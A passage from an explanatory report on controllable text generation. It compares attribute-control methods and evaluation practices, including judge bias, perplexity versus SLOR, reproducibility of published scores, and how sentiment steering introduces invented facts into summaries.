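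The targets in the LingGen tests came from real texts, which guarantees that each combination is possible. The tests covered requests for 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 attributes and measured the squared error, with each attribute scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. LingGen, built on a model with 350 million parameters, had an average error of 1.08. The same model without control averaged 2.00, an earlier trained method called PTG averaged 1.71, and a prompted Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 3.11. PTG was better than LingGen when the request covered all 40 attributes, with an error of 0.60 against 0.90.

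Two unrelated texts should differ by about 2 on this measure, so the uncontrolled model did as well as chance. The prompted Llama did worse than chance overall, perhaps because a chat model's usual style differs from that of the texts that supplied the targets. A text with an average value for every attribute would score about 1, so LingGen's 1.08 is unimpressive. But LingGen's accuracy must vary widely between attributes, because it missed the requested word count by only 1.8 words on average, compared with 10.4 for the prompted Llama and 14.1 for the uncontrolled model.

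### Overshooting, side effects and values out of reach

A model can reach the requested degree and change something else on the way. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate these errors by treating each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the actual one. The total error is the length of z* − ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

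- miscalibration is the part along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested change
- the side-effect score is the part at right angles to that direction, divided by the length of the actual change

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 and the same formality. The model's rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.8. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3, which the user didn't request, and the whole change has a length of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

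Chang and colleagues found almost exactly this side-effect score, a median of 0.72, for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the best of the Llama models they tested. They made 2,048 requests to change reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using words like "slightly" and "much" for the degree. The rewrites typically moved about as far off the requested direction as along it. Each request covered three of the four attributes, and some of the side effect came from changing those three in the wrong proportions rather than from changing the fourth.

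Miscalibration fell from 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but side effects stayed high. GPT models up to GPT-4.1, Qwen3 models and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed similar patterns. Rewording the prompt, for example to tell the model not to change anything else, didn't work. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one did, but it took a lot of computation. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, but it didn't eliminate side effects.

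The formality score in this study depends on how often a text uses different parts of speech. The score may change even when a reader wouldn't call the text more or less formal, so some of the measured side effects may not matter to users.

Sometimes no prompt of the permitted kind will produce the requested value. *GenCtrl* (2026) and *Controllable AI* (2026) estimate a model's reachable set, meaning all the attribute values that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce. *Controllable AI* divides an attribute's range into small cells and uses sampled dialogues to estimate which cells the model can reach. Its stricter version of the set includes only values the model can reach from most starting points, such as 90% of them.

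If each dialogue has a 1% chance of producing a text in a certain cell, the chance that 300 dialogues all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 misses, one can be fairly confident that such texts are rare, but not that they're impossible.

In one test, *Controllable AI* corrected the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on formality after each attempt, without giving it worked examples. After five turns, most of the formality range still counted as unreachable. This result applies only to that model and that kind of feedback, and worked examples might make more of the range reachable. *GenCtrl* likewise warns that its guarantees don't apply to a different setup. It also treats the model as a black box, so it can't explain why a value is unreachable.

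### Two attributes in one request

Sentiment and topic seem easy to combine, since people can write favorably or unfavorably about almost anything. Yet the models that Zhu and colleagues tested did much worse when a prompt asked for both:

| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Both | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% | 81.6% |
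| Qwen2 72B | 87.4% | 91.7% | 70.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 91.2% | 62.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.0% | 90.9% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 89.9% | 64.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.4% | 84.7% | 59.0% | 74.9% |

The last column is the product of the sentiment and topic rates. Every model's success rate for both attributes together was 10 to 16 percentage points lower. The classifiers may account for part of this gap, since they could be less accurate on texts that combine a topic and a sentiment in unusual ways. But the models could also improve. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2 72B on about 10,000 GPT-4-written examples per task, its success rate for both attributes together rose to 79.4%.

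Labroo and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts that specify degrees. When the prompt for a story also set a random level of persuasiveness, the rank correlation for humor fell from 0.81 to 0.33 for Llama and from 0.95 to 0.74 for Gemma, but only from 0.92 to 0.88 for Qwen. The three models are about the same size, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Because the effect varied so much between them, newer models may not have the same weakness.

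Some attributes limit each other regardless of the model. Elgaar and Amiri found that LingGen matched a target for total words less accurately when it also had to match a given share of unique words. But it matched a target for words per sentence more accurately when it was also given a target number of sentences.

Other links between attributes come from the training data. Few texts are labelled for several attributes, so researchers often combine collections that are each labelled for one. If the sentiment labels come from movie reviews and the topic labels from news, the model sees few labelled examples of cheerful news. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, call such uneven links a "stereotype" and report that it significantly affects control over several attributes at once. They create artificial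 internal representations to balance the combinations during training.

*A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the usual training sets are biased and contain correlated attributes. Adding new sentences and labels to the data before instruction tuning raised accuracy by 20% and weakened the correlations. At least some failures to combine attributes therefore come from the training data, and better examples can reduce them.

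### When multiplying classifiers goes wrong

With guided decoding, the obvious way to request two labels a and b is to multiply the probabilities from two classifiers. The exact formula from Bayes' rule is

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x) × p(b | x, a)

Multiplying separate classifiers replaces the last factor with p(b | x). This assumes that the labels are independent given the text, meaning that a provides no further information about b once the text is known. The assumption is often nearly true for a finished review, because the text determines both labels, but it can be badly wrong for an unfinished one, because both labels depend on words not yet written.

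Suppose a user wants a text that is both formal and childlike. After one candidate word, 50% of the likely continuations are formal and 50% are childlike, but only 2% are both. After another word, 30% are formal, 30% are childlike and 6% are both. The program multiplies the formal and childlike proportions, which gives 0.25 for the first word and 0.09 for the second, so it favors the first word even though the second is three times as likely to lead to a text that is both.

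Overlapping attributes cause a different error, because the program counts the same evidence twice. Suppose texts are romantic exactly when they are loving, and both classifiers give 0.9 after one word and 0.3 after another. The products are 0.81 and 0.09, so a preference of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, the same effect as doubling the weight on a single attribute.

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* combines language models instead of classifiers, using a weighted sum of their log probabilities. In *Palette of Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that this linear combination also treats the attributes as independent. In their example, a model with a child's tone also tends to be informal, so adding it to a formal model makes the output less formal.

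Their method, Palette, multiplies each attribute's weight by a coefficient that depends on the word. They derive the coefficient by minimizing a measure of the overlap between attributes, which gives 1 + 1/p, where p is the probability of the word under that attribute's model. This becomes enormous for improbable words, so in practice they use

c = 1 + 1/σ(p), where σ(p) = 1 / (1 + e^−p)

A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so σ(p) lies between 0.50 and 0.73, and the coefficient c falls from 3 to 2.37 as p rises. The coefficient is only about a quarter larger for the least probable word than for a word with probability 1, so in practice Palette's treatment of each attribute stays close to an ordinary linear combination.

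The measured improvement in control is correspondingly small. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 two conflicting prompts, one for inoffensive text with a slightly negative sentiment and one for a very positive sentiment. The average score for positive sentiment was 0.556 with Palette and 0.533 with the linear combination. With the sentiments reversed, the gain was 0.013. Palette reduced perplexity much more, from 15.5 to 6.6 in the first case. That may mean better text, but very predictable text also has a low perplexity.

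*C3TG* deals with conflicts mainly after the first draft. To write the draft, it mixes the predictions qᵢ of Llama 2 models, each trained on one attribute, as a weighted geometric mean:

p(xₜ | …) ∝ Π qᵢ(xₜ | …)^(λᵢ/Λ)

Here λᵢ is the importance of attribute i and Λ is the sum of these values. If a model for joy gives a word a probability of 0.4 and a model for politeness gives it 0.1, equal weights produce √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2 before rescaling. Because the exponents add up to one, each additional attribute weakens the influence of the others.

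Classifiers then score the draft, and the program tries to lower a quantity called energy:

E = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ − Cⱼ′|

The first sum measures how far the scores C are from their targets T. The second penalizes changes from the previous scores C′ in attributes that should stay the same, with α and β as weights. Suppose all weights are 1, the target for joy is 0.9, and the draft scores 0.5, which gives an energy of 0.4. A rewrite that raises joy to 0.8 but changes politeness by 0.2 has an energy of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it is an improvement. If politeness changes by 0.4 instead, the energy is 0.5 and the rewrite counts as worse.

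Llama 2 turns the scores into written prompts for the rewriting, such as an instruction to increase joy while keeping the theme of courage. The program repeats this until the energy is low enough or it runs out of attempts.

*C3TG* reports one test with conflicting emotions, fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, and another with overlapping attributes, romance and love both at 0.7. "Drift" is the average change in attributes that weren't part of the request:

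| Method | Fear and joy: error | Fear and joy: drift | Romance and love: error | Romance and love: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| *C3TG* | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

These are large improvements, but they depend on repeated rewriting. In the main test, on short everyday stories, *C3TG*'s accuracy was 65% without rewriting, 74% after one round and 90% with the full procedure, while a plain prompt reached 89%. Human judges found no real difference in how well those stories matched the requested attributes, rating *C3TG* 4.74 out of 5 and the plain prompt 4.73. The full procedure did help on longer and more varied writing prompts, where *C3TG* was rated 3.65 and the plain prompt 3.24.

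## How control is measured and whether reported results hold up

DExperts scored 94% for positive sentiment, and GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 92% for sentiment. The tests used different openings and judges, so the scores don't show which of the two controls sentiment better.

### The usual test

In a typical test, the model continues a fixed set of openings. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, used 35 short openings from Dathathri and colleagues' PPLM experiments. For each opening, they requested every combination of two sentiments and four topics and generated five continuations per request, for a total of 1,400 texts. Classifiers then labelled the texts, and the control score was the share whose labels matched the request.

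This score has to be compared with chance. If the test asks for positive and negative text equally often, a method that ignores the request scores 50%, even if it writes only positive text. With four topics, chance is 25%, and for sentiment and topic together it is 12.5%.

Most studies also score variety and fluency. The usual measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. The phrase "a perfect stout and a perfect stout" has four different words out of seven, so its distinct-1 is 0.57. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity.

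Researchers rarely use the same openings and the same judge. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, by Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz, gives the example of three papers on sentiment control. One used book openings, one used the PPLM openings and one used web text, and each used a different classifier as the judge.

### Judges that are too easy to satisfy

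The control score is least trustworthy when the judge resembles the classifier that guided the text. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, compared methods that repeatedly adjust a text until a sentiment classifier accepts it. They scored the results with that classifier, with an outside classifier and with human readers:

| Method | Guiding classifier | Outside classifier | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
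| Mix&Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% |
| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% |
| MuCola | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% |

Mix&Match ranked first when scored by the guiding classifier and last when rated by readers. The outside classifier gave lower scores but still ranked Mix&Match above BOLT, so using a different classifier solves only part of the problem. Some of the gap may arise because a two-label classifier must label every text positive or negative, while a reader may consider a text neither.

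The sample texts show that a few obvious words can be enough for a classifier to detect the target attribute. When prompted for a positive continuation of "The chicken", MuCola generated "is a perfect, and very, very, very, very". Mix&Match generated text that described the chicken as "exceptional" and then changed the subject to judges' chambers.

Relying on a classifier alone can produce incoherent or irrelevant text. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested a method that works backward from a classifier to produce reviews with a requested sentiment, cuisine and verb tense. None of its 20 texts was a fluent review. Nine were strings of repeated or jumbled words, and the other eleven were mostly grammatical fragments about unrelated things such as city news. As judged by the language model Claude Opus 4.7, the texts expressed an average of 0.80 of the three requested attributes, less than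 the 1.2 expected from guessing, because much of the text expressed no attribute.

A judge can also favor a method because both were trained on the same dataset. Gu and colleagues trained their method on part of AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, and trained the topic judge on the rest. The two shared no training texts, but both learned AG News's boundaries between topics such as business and technology. A method trained on other news might learn different boundaries and score lower as a result.

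### Perplexity and SLOR

Perplexity penalizes rare words even when they are the right ones. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, is meant to correct for this. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) traces it to a 2012 paper by Pauls and Klein on whether sentences are acceptable, and notes that it correlates well with human fluency ratings. For a text x of N tokens, it is

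SLOR(x) = (1/N) × [ln p(x) − ln p_u(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that a language model gives the text, and p_u(x) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, ignoring context. A higher SLOR means that the words are more probable in their context than their frequencies alone would suggest.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which is equally fluent. Suppose the first five words have a total log-probability of −10, "France" has a probability of 0.02 as the next word and "Tuvalu" 0.0002, and the two names' overall frequencies are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Perplexity is then 10.2 for the first sentence and 21.9 for the second. SLOR is the same for both, because each name is 200 times as probable at the end of this sentence as it is in general.

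Perplexity and SLOR can rank systems very differently. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, the chat model Falcon 40B, given a plain request, had an average perplexity of 1,911. It ranked eleventh of 13 entries by perplexity but fifth by SLOR. Lorandi and Belz suggest that perplexity may give worse scores to good but less common text. Without the two chat models, the measures agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.98 (negative because lower perplexity is better).

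A few extreme texts could also explain Falcon's result. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 190,000, the average is about 1,920. SLOR uses logarithms, so that one text would lower the average SLOR by only 0.09.

Most of the SLOR values in this test are between 11 and 13, which is also suspiciously high. Since ln p(x) can't be above zero, a SLOR of 12 implies that the typical token has an overall frequency below 1 in 160,000. That can't be right, because ordinary text is full of words like "the" and "is". Lorandi and Belz got the frequencies from language models instead of counting words, and the models may have estimated how often a text begins with each token. If so, their SLOR scores may not correct for rare words as intended.

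SLOR doesn't detect a lack of variety. CTRL had the highest SLOR in the topic test, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89% for GeDi.

### Twelve systems, one test

Lorandi and Belz set out to test control methods under the same conditions. In September 2023 they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and found 44 suitable papers on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten systems had both code and trained models available. They dropped two of these because their topics were incompatible, then added two well-known methods from elsewhere and two chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B.

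The evaluation used the 35 PPLM openings, 5,000 openings from web text, 1,571 from short stories and 625 from a collection of captions. Each system ran three times with different random seeds. The averages are weighted by the number of openings, so the web text accounts for 69% of each score.

Three classifiers judged each attribute, and the control score is the average of their results. The table also gives the average time per text:

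| System | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds (sentiment / topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – | 0.50 / – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 / 3.15 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain request | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 / 1.92 |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% | 2.41 / 2.41 |
| Falcon 40B, plain request | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 / 1.35 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 / 11.71 |
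| Falcon 40B, with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% | 3.20 / 2.91 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 22.80 / – |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% | 14.69 / 12.09 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 0.19 / – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% | – / 1.93 |

Prior CTG and DisCup put learned vectors in front of the text, and CAT-PAW varies the strength of guidance from word to word. Of the other two of the twelve systems, Lorandi and Belz tested Multi CTG only on sentiment and topic together, and C BART only on keywords. C BART included every requested keyword in every text, while Llama 2, given a plain request, did so in 28% of texts.

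The sentiment classifiers differed most on GeDi. T5 classified 97.6% of GeDi's texts as having the requested sentiment, DistilBERT 95.0% and DeBERTa 81.0%. GeDi therefore ranks third when the three scores are averaged, but it would rank first, with 97.4%, if each text were given the majority label.

DeBERTa's results differ from those of DistilBERT and T5 partly because those two were trained on the same movie-review sentences. DeBERTa was also the least accurate of the three on real Yelp reviews, classifying 85.7% correctly. The reported figures imply that it mistook about 27% of positive reviews for negative ones but only 1% or 2% of negative reviews for positive ones. A method scored by such a classifier can therefore lose points for text that is in fact positive.

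DeBERTa classified 92.3% of Prior CTG's texts as having the requested sentiment, a higher rate than for real reviews. The sentiment in these texts may be more obvious than in real reviews. The texts may also suit this classifier, which comes from the same researchers as Prior CTG.

The topic scores are harder to compare. All three topic classifiers used for scoring were trained on AG News, as were Prior CTG and GeDi, which gives those two systems an advantage. Lorandi and Belz also couldn't match every topic to the older systems. PPLM and CAT-PAW could be tested only on science and technology, the easiest topic for every system, and CTRL had no label for world news. PPLM's 72.1% covers just that one topic, so it doesn't show that PPLM controls topics in general better than Llama 2.

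The reported times are also hard to compare directly, because the maximum length was 20 tokens for DExperts and DisCup, 100 for GeDi and the chat models, and 256 for CTRL. The chat models also ran on a different graphics card. PPLM and Prior CTG can be compared more fairly on topic, where both had a limit of 50 tokens and ran on the same type of card, and PPLM took 38 times as long as Prior CTG.

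### Two scores at chance

DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% with all three sentiment judges, almost exactly what a method with no control would score. These scores may reflect how Lorandi and Belz ran DExperts more than the method itself. Their appendix lists its steering strength, α, as 0.0. If that is correct, the expert and anti-expert were both switched off, and the comparison measured unguided GPT-2. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

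Multi CTG's results are just as close to chance. It matched the requested sentiment 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%. But Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, had already run the same system with its developers' code and obtained 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic, close to the 86.7% and 84.8% the developers had reported.

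The requested labels may not have affected the texts in the later run. If a program produced the same text for all eight combinations of sentiment and topic, one in eight would match both labels. The low variety of Multi CTG's output fits this explanation, as only 14% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 36% for Prior CTG. Lorandi and Belz don't report whether texts were repeated across labels, so this is a guess.

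### Old scores and new ones

Lorandi and Belz could compare their scores with the original papers for six systems, which gave eight pairs of results on the same openings:

| System and attribute | Original paper | New comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
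| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few pairs. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

DExperts has a large influence on that correlation. Without it, the figure rises to about 0.74, although seven pairs are still too few for a precise estimate. The remaining differences are large enough to matter, but four scores were lower and three were higher. CAT-PAW's topic score rose by 27 points, perhaps because the new test used only its science and technology topics.

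In their 2024 study, Lorandi and Belz changed much less. They generated new texts with the original code and trained models for Multi CTG and several versions of Prior CTG, and scored control with the original judges. The exact numbers changed slightly, but all 31 comparisons between systems came out the same way. On sentiment, the best version of Prior CTG scored 99.3%, close to the original 99.7%. In the later comparison, which used the same 35 openings but three judges, it scored 91.6%.

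These results suggest that the original scores for these systems were measured accurately but depended on the judge and the setup. However, the 2024 study found that the paper on Prior CTG misreported its judge of toxicity. The paper named Google's Perspective API, but the shared code used a different classifier.

### Sentiment and topic together

Studies that control two attributes often report the average of the two success rates, which can be much higher than the share of texts with both attributes. When the average is 75%, that share can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. For example, if every text has the right sentiment but only half have the right topic, the average is 75%, but only 50% of the texts have both.

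Lorandi and Belz report both measures:

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain request | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 77.5% | 48.7% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Falcon 40B, plain request | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Falcon 40B, with examples | 63.7% | 37.9% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
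| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The paper's text ranks PPLM first by both the average and joint success, but its table puts Prior CTG slightly ahead on both, by 2 points in joint success. PPLM presumably had to handle only science and technology here too.

Adding a second attribute reduced Prior CTG's accuracy much more than Llama 2's. Based on the label chosen by most judges, Prior CTG's scores were 92.4% for sentiment and 82.7% for topic when it controlled one attribute at a time. When it controlled both, they fell to 85.5% and 64.9%. Llama 2's scores barely changed, from 89.1% to 87.6% for sentiment and from 56.0% to 55.7% for topic. Llama 2's joint score is low mainly because it was already weak on topic when controlling that attribute alone.

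Zhu and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-4 did lose accuracy when a prompt asked for both attributes. Their test used different classifiers and requests, so it isn't clear whether the models or the tests account for the difference.

### Specialized systems against prompting

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Even their own study provides only weak evidence of this for sentiment. Llama 2, given a plain request, scored within two points of the best system and ahead of PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts.

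The gap on topic was much larger, nearly 29 points between Prior CTG and Llama 2. But the prompt used phrases such as "with a World topic" without explaining that "World" in AG News means international news. Prior CTG and GeDi had learned what that label meant from thousands of examples. The test therefore measures familiarity with AG News labels as well as the ability to write about a topic.

The prompts with examples were a poor test of whether examples help, because neutral sentences were labeled as having a sentiment. One about the moon's interior was labeled "positive", and one about the size of a sail was labeled "negative". A model that learned from these examples would write neutral text, which may be why both chat models did worse with them.

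The comparison shows that small systems can match or beat much larger chat models on the labels they were trained for. Prior CTG needed 6.6 GB of memory, while Llama 2 needed 138 GB. But both chat models date from 2023, so the study can't show whether specialized systems still have an advantage. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, later models scored 85% to 94% on topic with a prompt alone. Those scores aren't directly comparable with this study's, but they make it doubtful that systems built on GPT-2 have a large general advantage.

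### Human and language-model judges

Lorandi and Belz used only automatic measures, which they acknowledge may miss aspects of quality that human readers would notice. Human evaluation also has problems. Two groups repeated parts of the human evaluation of DExperts, though not the sentiment test. In *ReproHum #0927-3* (2024), raters again found DExperts' text less toxic and more fluent, but they gave all the methods higher scores than the original raters had. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, concluded that the original evaluation was not comprehensive enough for meaningful comparisons.

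People disagree more about some attributes than others. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), human raters had an agreement ratio of 0.78 for content but 0.64 for style. A judge of style therefore can't be expected to match every reader.

Language models now often replace both classifiers and people in judging generated text. They can follow a written definition of an attribute, so they don't need to be trained on a collection such as AG News. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a model judge with people who labelled stories for genre, tone, style and several aspects of quality. The people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. On genre, tone and style, the judge agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

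This doesn't mean the judge recognized style better than a person, because the study compared it with the combined human judgment. Suppose three people and a model each label 80% of texts correctly, with independent errors and only two possible labels. Any two people would agree on 68% of texts. A majority vote among the three people would be right on 90%, so the model would agree with the majority on 74%, even though it is no more accurate than any one person.

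A fairer comparison leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least as well as that annotator does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators and applies it to six models, including GPT-4o.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly all the texts have the same label. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two human annotators on 100 texts. The model agreed with the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. The two annotators agreed with each other on sentiment 98% of the time, but their kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. Kappa is

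κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label 99 of the 100 texts positive but choose different texts as the negative one, they agree on 98 texts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01, the value in the study.

*Steering Without Breaking* treats the raw agreement as more informative in such cases. That is reasonable for describing how often the annotators agreed, but neither number shows that the model can tell positive from negative. A judge that gave every text the more common label would also have scored about 99%. A useful test of a sentiment judge needs plenty of texts with each label.

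On formality, for example, the model's judgments matched people's for 89% of texts overall but for only 55% of those in the "informal" category. A method that wrote informal text perfectly could therefore score not much above 50% when judged by this model.

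## What happens to facts and other properties of the text

A sentiment judge checks whether a beer review sounds enthusiastic. It has no information about the beer, so a model can get a perfect control score with made-up praise.

### Why some attributes change the facts

Some attributes concern only the wording. "The finish is markedly astringent" and "It leaves your mouth dry" make much the same claim, so a model can simplify a beer review without altering a fact. A star rating depends on what the review says about the beer. If a stout is flat and sour, a model writing a five-star review has to leave out the faults and, once it runs out of true things to praise, invent merits. Topic is an intermediate case. A model can focus on a topic that the source covers, but it has to invent material on one that the source never mentions.

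Guided decoding makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a model is summarizing a source s, such as a bad review of that stout, and a classifier steers the summary x towards positive sentiment. Ignoring the complications of choosing one word at a time, the probability of a summary is proportional to

p(x|s) × p(a|x)^ω

The classifier's term doesn't depend on the source s, so false praise counts as much as true praise. In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the true sentence "The label is attractive" and 0.001 to the false sentence "The flavor is superb". The classifier gives the true sentence a 0.70 probability of being positive and the false one 0.99. Without guidance, the true sentence is 20 times as probable as the false one. At a classifier weight of 3 it is about 7 times as probable, and at a weight of 10 the false sentence is more probable. A steering vector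 has the same weakness because it doesn't change with the source.

The beer-review network had no source text. When Lipton and colleagues requested a review of a fruit or vegetable beer, the generated review began by thanking "Mikeygrootia" for the chance to try the beer, but no user of that name exists in the dataset. The network had presumably learned that some reviewers open by thanking another member, and because it writes one character at a time, it could spell out a name it had never seen. The request specified only a category, so the review doesn't contradict it, but a reader who took the review for a real one would be misled.

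### Steering the sentiment, topic and readability of summaries

Summaries are a better test of accuracy because a reader can compare them with the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering vectors on summaries of messenger conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built each vector from about 100 pairs of contrasting texts, tried strengths from −5 to 5, and usually summarized 250 documents per setting.

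Steering changed all three attributes at every model size. These are the averages for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.29 | 0.11 | 13.7 |
| Prompt against the attribute | −0.42 | 0.15 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.02 | 0.16 | 12.6 |
| Prompt for the attribute | 0.30 | 0.19 | 10.4 |
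| Steering, strength 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 10.2 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 11.1 |

Sentiment is the VADER score, from −1 to 1. Topic is the share of the summary that a topic model assigns to the requested topic. The last column gives the estimated US school grade needed to understand the text. Positive steering is meant to make the language simpler.

At a strength of 1, steering had about the same effect as a prompt. The paper states that it matches or exceeds prompting on sentiment, but a second sentiment classifier scored positive steering at only 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the prompt. At a strength of 2, steering had a much larger effect than prompting on sentiment and topic, though it simplified the text slightly less than at a strength of 1. The sentiment scores also varied much less between articles at a strength of 2, which suggests that good and bad news sounded alike.

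### Invented facts, then repetition

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of failure as the steering strength increases. First the model invents facts that fit the attribute, and then it repeats words associated with the steering direction. In one example, the small Llama summarized an article about Finnair after flight MH17 was lost over Ukraine. Without steering, it wrote that people had criticized Finnair on social media and that the airline had backtracked on its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. At a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". It also named Singapore Airlines as the partner to whom Finnair expressed sympathy, although the plane belonged to Malaysia Airlines. That error is unrelated to sentiment, so not every mistake in a steered summary fits the attribute.

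Steering sentiment can make a model's summaries contradict their source articles more often. In 25 news summaries per setting, the 1-billion-parameter Llama produced 10 contradictions at a steering strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, compared with 4 without steering. The 8-billion-parameter Llama produced 3 and 4, compared with 1 without steering. Steering readability led to fewer contradictions in the smaller model than steering sentiment did, with 7 at −1.5 and 5 at 1.5.

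This fits the idea that sentiment depends more on content than readability does, but the samples are small. If each contradiction was in a different summary, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 10 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence that larger models make fewer errors is somewhat stronger, because the quality scores also fell less in larger models.

All the models lost a lot of quality at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The order of the two stages is less certain, since it rests on reading examples. The language model GPT-5 mini also rated some of the summaries from 0 to 1:

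| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In these summaries, fluency declined before faithfulness did. The summaries became simpler as the steering strength rose, so they appear to have been steered for readability. Steering for sentiment may still introduce invented facts before it reduces fluency.

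A change of style can also alter a claim. One article reported a warning that the United States was days away from causing a global economic disaster unless politicians agreed to raise the debt limit. A 3-billion-parameter Llama, prompted and steered towards complex language, wrote that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The version in simple language kept the condition, warning of trouble "if the politicians don't fix the debt limit".

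### What the quality scores measure

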